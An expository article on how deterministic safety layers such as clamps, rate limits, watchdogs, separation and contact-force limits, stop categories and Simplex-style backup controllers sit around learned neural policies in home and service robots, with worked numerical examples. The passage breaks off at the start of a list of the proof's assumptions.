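# Deterministic Safety Layers Around Learned Policies in Home and Service Robots

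## How a learned policy and a fixed safety layer share one robot

Home and service robots work in the same rooms as the people they serve. Older ones, such as the first robot vacuum cleaners, follow programs engineers wrote by hand. Many newer ones, with arms that can tidy a room or load a dishwasher, run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images, joint readings and often a spoken or written instruction into robot commands. Such a network can handle a cluttered table that no programmer described in advance, but nobody can fully predict what it will do.

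Engineers therefore put a second component, the safety layer, between the network and the motors. It is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same output, and it can limit, correct, replace or stop the policy's commands. Each time it does so is called an intervention. Most of the difficulties arise because the two components control the same robot while running at very different speeds and using different information.

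### From camera image to motor

Suppose someone asks a robot to clear the table. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a two-armed wheeled robot at Carnegie Mellon University for under $15,000, and their paper, *Pixel*, describes most of the steps in handling such a request. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, turns the request into an ordered list of skills. It may choose only from a fixed library, and the user confirms the list before the robot moves. Each skill has a short written instruction, which goes to the learned policy with images from one head camera and two wrist cameras.

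Each call to the policy returns an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands. On Pixel, a chunk has 50 steps and the robot runs 50 steps a second, so one chunk is a second of motion. Each step has 29 numbers that set the position and orientation of the head and the two grippers, and how far each gripper opens.

Predicting a chunk of motion at once reduces the build-up of small errors, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and keeps the robot supplied with commands while a large network computes. Robots usually carry out only part of each chunk. In a worked example in *VLALagBench* (2026), the policy predicts ten actions, and the robot executes five before switching to a new chunk. Robots discard the rest because later actions become unreliable without new camera images, a problem that the method in *When to Switch* (2026) tries to fix.

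The number of steps a robot executes from each chunk determines how often it calls the policy. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large learned policy that takes images and a language instruction and outputs motions. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the robots execute 15 or 25 steps of each 50-step chunk. Most run at 50 steps a second, so they call the policy two or three times a second. Similarly, the tabletop robot in *SparkVLA* (2026) receives about 20 commands a second from a model that can update its plan about four times a second.

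Computing a chunk also takes time. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to tolerate delays of up to 240 milliseconds. Running 25 steps takes another half second, so the final action before a switch can be based on images almost three quarters of a second old. If a cat jumps onto the table just after the camera takes an image, the arm may not react for that long. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) explains that pausing to wait for each new chunk changes how the robot moves, so that it no longer behaves as it did in training. Current systems instead compute the next chunk while the present one runs.

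Below the policy sits the motion controller. Pixel's runs 200 times a second and turns the targets for head and grippers into joint positions and a speed for the wheeled base. For each joint of the upper body, a simple law then sets the torque:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) + damping × (target speed − actual speed) + gravity compensation

The joint behaves like a damped spring, pulled towards a target position set by the policy. The torque grows with the gap between the joint's position and its target, so if a person's arm is in the way and the target is well beyond it, the robot pushes hard against the arm. Tao and colleagues also allow for an extra feedforward torque.

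The last stage is the motor drive. According to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, the company's arm, which many laboratories use, accepts torque, position or velocity commands a thousand times a second and reports its joint measurements at the same rate. Such an arm updates 300 to 500 times between two calls of a policy like π0.7.

The motion controller can itself be a learned network. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid maker Figure, describes replacing 109,504 lines of C++ with a neural network that issues 1,000 joint commands per second. On a robot like that, a limit placed above the network constrains only the network's inputs, so a rule meant to limit the motors has to act on the joint commands after the network issues them.

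### Why the policy's output needs a check

Developers train most of these policies by imitation. They collect demonstrations and adjust the network until it gives high probability to what the demonstrators did. Ai and colleagues write the goal as maximising the average of log π(actions | observations, context) over a dataset, where π is the policy and the context includes the instruction. That expression has no term for harm, so the policy avoids knocking over glasses to the extent that the people in the data avoided it, and the average covers only situations in the dataset. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and harm counts only if someone wrote it into that reward.

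A policy's output is unreliable in an out-of-distribution state, which is a situation unlike those in its training data. The network still produces an action chunk of the usual length and form, and nothing in the chunk's values shows that they are unreliable.

In Ai and colleagues' table-clearing data, rubbish went into the bin and dishes into a tub. They note that a model trained on such data will often ignore its instructions and copy this pattern, so they tested the reverse request, with dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub. π0.7 followed it much better than its predecessors. This is real progress in following instructions, but it does not clearly make the robot safer, because the same obedience can lead it to throw away dishes on request.

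Tao and colleagues note that small control errors accumulate over a long household task and carry the robot into views that the demonstrations hardly cover. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds that a mistake can stay hidden. For example, the robot may misread which object the user meant, yet every later step looks competent until the gripper touches something. Pixel's policies reached 82.0% average task progress on three household tasks and 78.7% on three others. These scores count milestones, such as picking up a cup or dropping it in the bin, and do not record collisions along the way.

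Pixel's policy also receives no joint readings, because many of its demonstrations came from people wearing sensors and so contain no robot joint data. The policy therefore can't directly tell how close an elbow is to the end of its range, and another component has to keep the joints within their limits.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) contrasts control theory with reinforcement learning. Control theory uses a mathematical model of the robot to prove that it will behave safely under stated conditions. Reinforcement learning adapts to new situations but gives up formal guarantees. Putting a fixed layer around a learned policy is an attempt to get some of both the adaptability and the guarantees.

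### Limit, correct, replace, stop

To decide when to intervene, the safety layer needs a definition of acceptable situations that rules out some in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a robot arm's hand is moving at 1 metre per second towards a wine glass 8 centimetres away and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 10 centimetres, so the arm can no longer stop in time, even though nothing has broken.

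*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines safety in terms of states, where a state is the set of quantities needed to predict what the robot and its surroundings will do next. The failure set contains the states that must never occur, such as a hand in collision with a glass. A safe set contains no failure states, and from every state in it, some way of controlling the robot keeps it inside the set indefinitely. A robot standing still in an empty room is in a small safe set, but a robot that does nothing is of little use to its owner. The largest safe set is the most useful because it leaves the policy the most freedom.

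The mildest of the four moves is to limit a command by forcing it back into its permitted range. Pixel clips commanded joint positions at the joints' bounds, and switches at both ends of its vertical lift cut the motor. Limits are usually applied in the motion controller or at the input to the motor drive. They need little information and almost no computing time, but they can alter the intended motion. Franka's programming library includes a limiter on how fast commands may change. It is off by default, and the reference page, ROS's *Class Robot*, warns users that it "could distort your motion."

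A more ambitious design corrects the command. The layer computes a different command, preferably close to the original, that respects a constraint. For example, it can make the wrist pass beside a vase instead of through it. The correction is made between the policy and the motion controller, or inside the controller, and requires a model of the robot and the position of the vase. A safety filter is a safety layer that checks every command and changes it only when it would break a constraint. Hsu and colleagues define the ideal filter as a function φ of the state x and the proposed command u. If u keeps the next state inside the largest safe set under every disturbance within the assumed bounds, then φ(x, u) = u. Otherwise, φ returns a different command that keeps the next state inside that set. With this filter, developers could train the policy for the task alone. Real filters approximate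 the ideal, for instance with control barrier functions, which limit how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe set.

A safety layer's corrections don't always override the learned policy. Pixel's motion controller pushes the robot's limbs apart once they come within 15 centimetres of each other, but this push is one term in a weighted sum that also includes the pull towards the policy's targets. Tao and colleagues describe it as soft repulsion, as opposed to a hard constraint. It applies only between the robot's own parts, so the learned policy must still steer the robot around the coffee table.

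When small changes to the policy's commands aren't enough, the safety layer can replace them. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to trust, sends its own commands to the motion controller in place of the action chunk. Small versions of this are common. If Pixel runs out of queued actions, it holds its last target until a new chunk arrives. Franka Robotics' *Minimum system and network requirements* states that when a Franka arm misses a single motion command, it extrapolates from the previous ones.

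The same document contains a clear case of the fourth move. The arm stops if it misses 20 commands in a row, which takes 20 milliseconds, or if successive commands differ too much. Both are protective stops, which respond automatically to a safety condition, unlike the emergency stop, which a person presses. A stop can start anywhere on the path and takes effect at the motors.

A rule's position in the control system determines what information it can use and how fast it can react. A rule near the motors can react within milliseconds, but its inputs are joint angles, speeds and torques. A rule near the planner reacts slowly, but it can use information such as whether a child is in the room. For example, the vision-language model that supervises Pixel's tasks can pause the robot if it detects an unsafe condition, but it checks about once every six seconds. The model is also a neural network,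 so the pause depends on a learned judgement even though the code that carries it out is fixed.

### Physical and semantic safety

Speed limits and safety filters mostly address physical harms, such as collisions, crushing, and a robot or heavy object falling on someone. Engineers can express these in distances, speeds and forces. Semantic safety concerns what objects and situations mean. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard examples: a soft toy must not go on a hot stove, a person with a nut allergy must not get peanuts, and a wine glass should stay upright while the robot carries it.

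The arm movement that puts a soft toy on a stove can be identical to one that puts a pan there, so no rule about speed or force can separate the two. A rule about toys and stoves could, but Sermanet and colleagues define semantic constraints partly by the fact that nobody can list them all, and many of them depend on context. For example, cutting off a table leg with a chainsaw is reasonable for a demolition robot but alarming for a butler robot. Fixed rules are therefore much better suited to preventing physical harm than semantic harm, where they can cover only the cases that someone thought of.

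Kim and colleagues also distinguish procedural safety, which means keeping steps in a workable order, and operational safety, which means recognising when the robot should no longer continue on its own. The simpler division into physical and semantic safety is usually enough to decide where a rule belongs on the path from image to motor, because physical rules can be applied near the motors, while semantic rules need a description of the scene.

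### What "deterministic" covers

Determinism alone does not make a policy safe. Policies such as Pixel's and π0.7 build each chunk from random noise, so the same images can lead to different motions. A developer could make such a policy deterministic by fixing the random numbers, but nobody could say in advance what it would do with an unfamiliar image. A safety layer is valuable because its rules are deterministic and also short and explicit enough for a person to analyse before the robot moves.

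That analysis does not check whether the rule's inputs are accurate. Suppose a rule halts the arm whenever a person is within half a metre. If the distance comes from a neural network that misses a toddler behind a laundry basket, the rule receives "no person" and, as designed, does nothing. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, plans a path that looks clear, and reacts when it has too little room to stop. The rule that uses the end switches on Pixel's lift is equally deterministic but deserves far more trust, because its input is physical contact with a switch.

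A fixed rule can also contain a wrong number. The 10-centimetre stopping distance above assumed a certain braking power. If the hand holds a full saucepan and can brake only half as hard, the stopping distance doubles, and the rule will be wrong every time the hand carries that load. Brunke and colleagues mention unknown payloads as a typical uncertainty and stress that safety guarantees depend on the assumptions built into the problem. Hsu and colleagues answer the complaint that such guarantees promise "absolute safety" by explaining that a guarantee rules out only a specified kind of failure under stated conditions, and sometimes only with a certain probability. They think a probabilistic guarantee may be acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner, which shouldn't bump into toddlers but can do limited damage if it very occasionally does.

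### Why homes are harder than factories

A traditional factory enforces the assumptions its robots rely on. A fence keeps people out, anyone who enters has been trained, and parts arrive in known places. The robot stops if the gate opens, a rule that needs input from only one switch.

A home offers none of this, and visitors haven't read the robot's manual. Children and pets move suddenly, sit below the height of many sensors and treat the robot as a toy. Sermanet and colleagues' test set includes a recycling robot that is told to ignore a curious child beside it and keep crushing rubbish. Furniture moves and clutter changes by the hour, which puts the learned policy in unfamiliar states and hides people from the sensors the safety layer depends on.

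Household work also requires contact. A robot couldn't clear the table if a rule forbade it to touch anything, or hand someone a snack if it weren't allowed to approach people. Kim and colleagues find that formal support for safety is weak in long tasks like these, which involve a lot of contact. Pixel's gripper closes with more than 90 newtons of force, roughly the weight of nine kilograms, which helps it hold heavy objects. Tao and colleagues use the same gripper to take a jacket from a person's hands.

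## Speed, distance and force limits, watchdogs and stops

The simplest safety layer compares numbers with fixed bounds. It needs the latest command, the joint readings and a clock, and it works the same way whether the robot is folding towels or loading a dishwasher. Engineers can test each check on its own and leave it unchanged when they retrain the policy.

### Checking each command

UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide to moving policies from simulation onto real robots, lists the checks that belong between a policy and the motor driver. The controller first rejects any command that has the wrong data type, the wrong number of entries or a value that isn't finite. One such value is NaN ("not a number"), which a network can produce through faulty arithmetic such as dividing zero by zero. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a later rule such as "if the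 target is above the maximum, use the maximum" would let it through to the motors.

Next, the controller clamps each joint target to the joint's permitted range. The network's raw output often has to be converted to an angle first. In UniLabSim's sample configuration for a humanoid, the software multiplies each output by 2.0 and adds the joint's default angle, so an output of 0.9 on a joint with a default of 0.4 radians becomes a target of 2.2 radians. A clamp placed before the conversion would check 0.9 instead of 2.2.

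The controller then limits how far a target may move in one step. At 50 commands a second, a limit of 0.02 radians per step caps the joint's speed at 1 radian per second, or 0.7 metres per second for a hand 70 centimetres from the joint. This check is especially useful when the robot switches action chunks, because the two chunks can have different target positions for the arm. UniLabSim lets the controller reject a large jump or shorten it, and adds a rate limit that spreads any remaining change over time.

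UniLabSim applies the rate limit after the clamp, which avoids a delay when a joint reverses from its limit. Suppose a joint may not go past 2.0 radians and the policy commands 3.0. If the rate limiter runs first and calculates each step from its own last output, that output climbs to 3.0 while the clamp holds the joint at 2.0. When the policy then commands 1.8, the limiter's output must come down from 3.0 in steps of 0.02, so the joint stays still for 50 steps, or one second, before it starts to move back.

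Applying the clamp and the rate limit in the wrong order can also cause jolts. If someone has pushed the arm past its limit by hand, a clamp applied last sends it back to the boundary in a single step, whereas a rate limit applied last can bring it back gradually. Once the joint is back in range, the rate limit can't move it out again, because any point between two permitted positions is also permitted.

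Joint speed limits alone don't cap the hand's speed well, because several joints can move together and their speeds add up. Commercial arms therefore also limit the speed of the tool and the elbow. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) limited both the tool and the elbow of a UR10e, an industrial arm designed to work beside people, to 0.75 metres per second and 120 newtons. They set the arm to stop within 300 milliseconds and 30 centimetres.

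Torque limits cap how hard the spring-like joints can push. If the shoulder may add at most 20 newton-metres beyond what it needs to hold up the arm, a hand half a metre away can push steadily with no more than 40 newtons. The allowance for gravity has to cover the weight of whatever the robot is carrying, or the arm will sink.

A torque limit gives less protection against a sudden impact. Svarny and colleagues also tested a KUKA arm with a torque sensor in every joint and a limit on the external torque at each one. Lowering that limit from 30 to 10 newton-metres reduced impact forces by only about 5% on average. Most of the force apparently comes from the arm's mass and its speed at impact, so limiting speed before contact probably matters more than reacting sensitively afterwards.

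### When commands arrive late

A watchdog is a timer that restarts whenever a fresh command arrives. If the timer runs out, the controller acts without waiting for the policy. In UniLabSim, the controller can either hold the last safe target or enter a predefined safe state. Franka's arm extrapolates at first and then stops.

Holding the last command is reasonable if it was a position, because the arm moves there and stops, but if it was a velocity, the arm keeps moving. Even holding a position can be harmful, since an arm already pressing on someone will keep pressing until another limit takes effect.

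The watchdog's timeout is a compromise. At 0.5 metres per second, a robot with a 200-millisecond timeout can travel 10 centimetres before the watchdog reacts, but a much shorter timeout would trigger needless stops whenever the network slowed slightly. Robots that execute actions in chunks can avoid part of this problem by having the watchdog monitor the steady stream of motor commands instead of the irregular calls to the policy.

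A watchdog detects when commands stop arriving, but it can miss commands based on old information. If the camera software freezes, the policy may keep computing new chunks of commands from the same image, and they will all arrive on time. Engineers can catch this by attaching the image's capture time to each command and having the safety layer reject commands whose image is too old.

UniLabSim recommends testing these checks before connecting the policy to the motors. The engineer sends a NaN to confirm that the controller rejects it, sends a target outside the joint's range to confirm that the controller clamps it, and cuts the feed mid-run to confirm that the robot enters its safe state.

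### Keeping a distance

None of these checks accounts for people. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, gives formulas for two ways of protecting someone nearby. Its content is now part of the revised industrial standard ISO 10218, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from a person that it can stop before the two meet. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the required distance:

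S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes, S_r is how far the robot moves while it reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while it brakes. C is how far a body part can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's position, and Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

If the person walks at a constant speed v_h and the robot brakes evenly from speed v_r, the formula becomes simpler. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses an equivalent version:

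S = v_h × (reaction time + braking time) + v_r × reaction time + ½ × v_r × braking time + sensing allowance

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed usually assumed when it isn't measured. The robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and the engineers allow 0.2 metres for sensing error.

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres.
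- The robot covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 metres while reacting.
- It covers another ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 metres while braking.
- With the 0.2 metres for sensing, the total is 0.965 metres, or about 0.97.

Two-thirds of that distance comes from the person's walking, so slowing the robot reduces it less than one might expect. If the same robot moves at 0.1 metres per second and brakes at the same rate, it stops in 0.06 seconds, but the required distance is still about 0.47 metres.

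Real sensors can make the distance much larger. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, used neural networks to find people in camera images. To measure the total delay, they had the robot controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera and timed how long the arm took to slow down. Because of the delays, they allowed for up to 1.4 metres of human movement. They also assumed that people within half a metre move at 2.0 metres per second instead of 1.6.

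The required distance can be a fixed number based on the worst case, or the controller can recalculate it from the current speeds. Recalculating allows a shorter distance when a person is standing still or walking away, but safety then also depends on measuring speed correctly. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a smaller distance for objects that aren't human, such as delivery vehicles in a factory, and use thermal cameras to distinguish them from people. This would probably help less in a home, which has fewer such vehicles and may have pets, which also give off body heat.

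In a small kitchen, someone standing at the counter is within a metre of almost everything the robot might need to reach. A robot that had to keep 0.97 metres away would hardly move while anyone was cooking. Home robots therefore rely on light bodies, force limits and compliance (joints or surfaces that give way when pushed).

### Allowing contact

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but keeps it slow enough that a collision stays below the thresholds for pain, which are lower than those for injury. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the speed limit by modelling a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The mass m_R represents the part of the robot's inertia that takes part in the impact, m_H represents the body part, and the spring of stiffness k represents the tissue.

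The spring compresses until robot and body part move at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, the energy that has gone into the spring by then is ½μv², where v is the speed of approach and μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H). A spring that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two equal at the highest permitted force F_max gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

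This limit is the same whether the robot bounces off or stays in contact after the moment of greatest compression. The body-region values come from ISO/TS 15066, and *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces them for 12 regions. The values for the hand are a force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms.

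The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole payload. For a Franka arm with no gripper or payload, Zanella and colleagues get 5.545 kilograms. If this arm hits a hand that is free to move away, μ is 0.54 kilograms. The specification doubles the force limit to 280 newtons for contacts shorter than half a second. The highest permitted speed for such a contact is then 280 / √(0.54 × 75,000), or about 1.39 metres per second.

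If the hand is resting on the worktop when the arm comes down on it, the hand can't recoil, so μ rises to the arm's full 5.545 kilograms. The force limit returns to 140 newtons because the contact may last. The permitted speed falls to 0.22 metres per second, less than a sixth of the earlier figure. The same calculation for other body regions gives the following speeds for the Franka arm.

| Body region | Force limit, lasting contact | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit, brief bump | Speed limit, body part trapped |
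|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.39 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.80 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.47 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

The face has no doubled limit for brief contact. The lower leg counts as having the mass of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull the leg back from an impact. The last column follows Zanella and colleagues, who argue that a trapped body part should count as immovable. They think ISO/TS 15066 may underestimate the danger because it lowers the force limit for lasting contact but keeps the ordinary mass of the body part.

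A robot that can't tell which part of a person it might hit has to assume it could hit the face. The Franka arm would then be limited to 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 where it could trap the person, and would need at least four seconds to move a cup 60 centimetres. Factory engineers can often rule out contact with the face by keeping the arm low, but in a home a low arm could still hit a toddler's face, which may be at table height.

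### How far to trust the contact limits

The limits are based largely on a study in Mainz that measured when pressure became painful for 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* traces them to a German project on workplaces with collaborative robots. The limits were not intended for children or frail older people, which is a serious gap for a home robot.

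*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that even adults began to feel pain below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, though the most they could bear was above them. Very few participants had even minor bruises after reaching the most pain they could bear. Contact at the permitted force may therefore hurt a healthy adult, but it seems unlikely to do lasting damage if the surface is blunt.

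The formula also only roughly predicts the force a real arm produces. Svarny and colleagues drove the UR10e and the KUKA arm into a measuring device 934 times. At the same speed, the force could more than double from one part of the workspace to another, and it was generally higher near the robot's base and near the table. The formula overestimated the force in some places and badly underestimated it in others.

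For a trapped hand, the formula gave the UR10e a limit of 0.13 metres per second across the whole workspace. The measurements supported a limit of 0.16 metres per second at a point 80 centimetres from the base and 40 centimetres above it. The UR10e also bounced back so quickly that the contact counted as brief, which would allow 0.36 metres per second. These results apply only to downward impacts by these two arms, but they are a good reason to measure a robot's impacts before relying on a calculated limit.

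Designers can raise the permitted speed by changing the robot's body. If a hand is trapped, an arm with a quarter of the effective mass may move twice as fast. Soft padding lowers the stiffness of the contact and spreads the force over a larger area. Zanella and colleagues note that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed when pressure is the limiting factor. Gearing also affects the permitted speed, because a motor geared down 100 to 1 adds 10,000 times its rotor's inertia to the joint. *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox for safe human-centered robotics* applies the contact formula to a gearbox that a person can push backwards.

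Robots can also combine distance and contact limits. In Bricher and Müller's experiment, a KUKA arm tightened screws on an engine block at full speed while the worker was far away, and slowed to a speed safe for contact when the worker came close. It finished up to 35% sooner than an arm that always moved slowly, and over 15% sooner than one that slowed when a laser scanner detected someone. The test involved one person and one task, but the approach suits a home better than stopping whenever someone walks past.

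Both formulas cover a single approach or impact. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* that long contact needs other measures, such as how long the load lasts and whether tissue has time to recover. For example, a robot helping someone out of a chair could stay within the collision speed limit throughout and still strain the person's shoulder.

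### Stopping, and keeping the stop independent

When limiting a command isn't enough, the robot has to stop. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 uses the motors to brake the robot and cuts the power once it is still.
- Category 2 uses the motors to brake the robot and leaves the power on, so that it can hold its position.

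A Category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts because it needs neither a functioning motor drive nor any calculation. But the motors no longer help with braking, so the arm coasts until friction or mechanical brakes stop it. An arm without brakes sinks under its own weight, and a robot on two legs falls over. The operator's button in UniLabSim's list works this way, removing torque instantly whatever the robot is doing.

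A category 1 stop is more predictable as long as the drives work, so its braking time is easier to include in the separation formula. Category 2 suits short interruptions. For example, the robot can hold a full pan level while a child walks past, then carry on. The motors still have power, so a fault could set the arm moving again, and another component has to check that the arm stays still. The standard permits only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

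A stop must also work when the main computer fails. That computer may run the policy, the camera drivers and an ordinary operating system, and a fault in any of them can freeze it. UniLabSim runs its checks on the robot's computer, so a crash could disable both the policy and the checks.

Machine builders use a separate safety controller for the most important stops. It is often a safety programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs a fixed program in a continuous loop. Many safety PLCs have two processors that compare results and trigger a stop if they disagree. The safety controller keeps the motors powered only while it receives the right signals, such as a closed emergency-stop circuit and a regular pulse from the main computer. A cut wire or a crashed computer interrupts those signals, so the robot stops without needing a command.

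Bricher and Müller's KUKA arm accepts changes to its speed limit during operation only through safety-rated inputs. One computer uses a neural network to find the person in the camera images, another calculates the distance, and a safety PLC passes the resulting limit to the robot. The PLC makes only the last step dependable, and in some poses the network failed to find the person. Bricher and Müller therefore call their work a feasibility study and say the system isn't ready for deployment.

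### Harm at low speed

All these limits concern how the robot moves and how hard it presses, so they do not cover harm from what it is holding. A robot can tip a kettle of boiling water over someone's lap at 5 centimetres per second, half the strictest speed limit in the table above, and burn the person without touching them.

Sharp objects cause a related problem because they concentrate a permitted force on a tiny area. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the ISO working group on industrial robot safety, gave the example of a force-limited robot handling a knife. She thinks limiting the robot's force doesn't make that task acceptable near people, and that the robot needs guarding.

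ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) has separate sections for collisions, substances and fluids, extreme temperatures, and autonomous decisions. A robot can meet every collision limit and still do harm through a bad decision. For example, it could bring an elderly person the wrong pills with every joint target in range, every command on time and a gentle handover.

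## Handing control to a trusted backup controller

A robot can obey every speed and force limit and still be too close to a wall to stop. To prevent that, the safety layer has to check whether the robot can still stop in time, and it needs a backup controller that can stop it. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could safely upgrade the software of a running control system.

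Simplex has three parts. An unverified high-performance controller, which in a modern home robot is the learned policy, normally drives the robot. A backup controller does less, but engineers have proved that it keeps the robot safe if it takes over in time. A decision module switches between the two. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of the other. According to Foo's summary, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha concluded that reliability depends on a simple, dependable core rather than on differences between components. By that reasoning, a second neural network trained on other data would make a poor backup.

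### One decision cycle

Runtime assurance is the general name for checking an unverified controller while it runs and overriding it when necessary. In their tutorial on the subject, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a decision cycle that works like this:

1. The decision module reads the robot's state, such as the speed of its base and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
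2. The policy proposes a command.
3. The decision module uses a model of the robot to predict its state at the end of the cycle if it carries out that command.
4. It checks whether the backup controller could keep the robot safe from the predicted state onwards.
5. If the backup could, the policy's command goes to the motors unchanged. If not, the backup's command goes instead.

A backup controller can take over too late to prevent a collision, as when an arm can no longer stop before it hits a wine glass. The decision module therefore checks whether the backup could still prevent a collision one cycle from now, because the policy's next command may use up the remaining room before the next check. If the check fails, there is still time to switch, because the current state passed the same check one cycle earlier.

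### A worked braking example

Suppose a wheeled base is driving towards a cupboard at 1.0 metre per second. Its backup controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds.

- Braking takes v²/2a = 1.0² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres.
- One more cycle at the present speed takes 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres.
- The engineers add a margin of 0.05 metres for errors in the measured distance.

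The backup must therefore take over at 0.40 metres. If the decision module used only the braking distance and the margin, it would leave the policy in control at 0.32 metres. One cycle later, the base would have 0.22 metres left but need 0.25.

At 2.0 metres per second, braking takes 1.00 metre and the extra cycle adds 0.20, so the backup must take over at 1.25 metres. Halving the speed reduces that distance by 0.85 metres, to 0.40, mainly because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A computer twice as fast would save only 0.10 metres.

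The decision also depends on the proposed command. When the base is 0.45 metres from the cupboard and moving at 1.0 metre per second, it may hold its speed but may not accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If it accelerated, it would cover 0.11 metres in the cycle, reach 1.2 metres per second and then need 0.36 metres to brake. With the margin, that totals 0.52 metres, which is more than the distance available.

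### Reachable sets and stored plans

These calculations assume that the base always brakes at exactly 2 metres per second squared. If the braking could be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2, and the measured speed could be off by up to 0.05 metres per second, the stopping distance is between 0.21 and 0.31 metres. A reachable set contains every state the robot could get into under such uncertainties. The decision module accepts a command only if the whole set stays clear of obstacles.

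For an arm, the calculation has to cover all the space its links might sweep through. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) divides a planned motion into short intervals, works out how far each joint could turn in each one, and encloses the resulting volume. Checking whole intervals also catches collisions between one command and the next. The enclosure is always somewhat larger than the true volume, so the layer sometimes rejects a harmless motion.

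Engineers can calculate in advance all the states from which the backup can recover, so the robot only has to do a quick lookup. Alternatively, the robot can simulate the backup's manoeuvre in every cycle. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better for complex robots and changing surroundings, but that its predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they go. A home robot probably needs at least some simulation, because the furniture around it gets moved.

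A robot that simulates a way to reach safety in every cycle can also store that plan. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) build their design around this idea in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. The policy proposes one command, and the backup controller extends it into a full plan, which might end with the robot at rest. The decision module checks the whole plan and replaces the stored plan with it only if it is safe. Either way, the robot then carries out the first command of the stored plan.

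A short induction proves that this works. The robot starts with a verified plan, such as standing still. In each cycle it either adopts another verified plan or continues the old one, the rest of which is still safe. It therefore has a safe plan in every cycle. This holds for any policy, even one that issues random commands, but each plan must end with something the robot can safely do indefinitely. For a wheeled robot, standing still is usually enough. Mehmood and colleagues have their simulated aircraft fly in circles that don't cross.

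Jung and colleagues apply the same idea to action chunks. While the arm carries out one group of commands, the safety layer checks the next 8 or 16 commands and looks for a stopping motion that could follow them. If the arm might hit something during either the commands or the stopping motion, it uses the stopping motion stored earlier. They ran this on a Franka arm that moved a bottle among wine glasses, and planning took about 0.42 seconds each time.

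In a simulated test of the safety layer, an arm had to pick a can out of clutter and put it in a bin. Two imitation-learned policies were each trained five times, and each trained version made 50 attempts. The safety layer eliminated collisions. For one policy, safe success (finishing without breaking a safety constraint) rose from 58% to 68%, but the average attempt took nearly twice as long, apparently because the policy kept outputting motions that the layer rejected. For the other, safe success fell from 62% to 58%. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tries to reduce such conflicts by braking the robot along the path the policy had already planned.

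A maze test by Jung and colleagues shows why the robot still needs the learned policy when it has a backup planner. They chose safety rules that the policy's training data had broken, and the policy alone reached the goal safely in only 15% of runs. The backup planner alone couldn't plan far enough ahead, so it succeeded in only 58% of runs, while the two together succeeded in 97%.

### What the proof assumes

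The induction is simple, but it depends on conditions that a home can easily break:

- The robot starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe.
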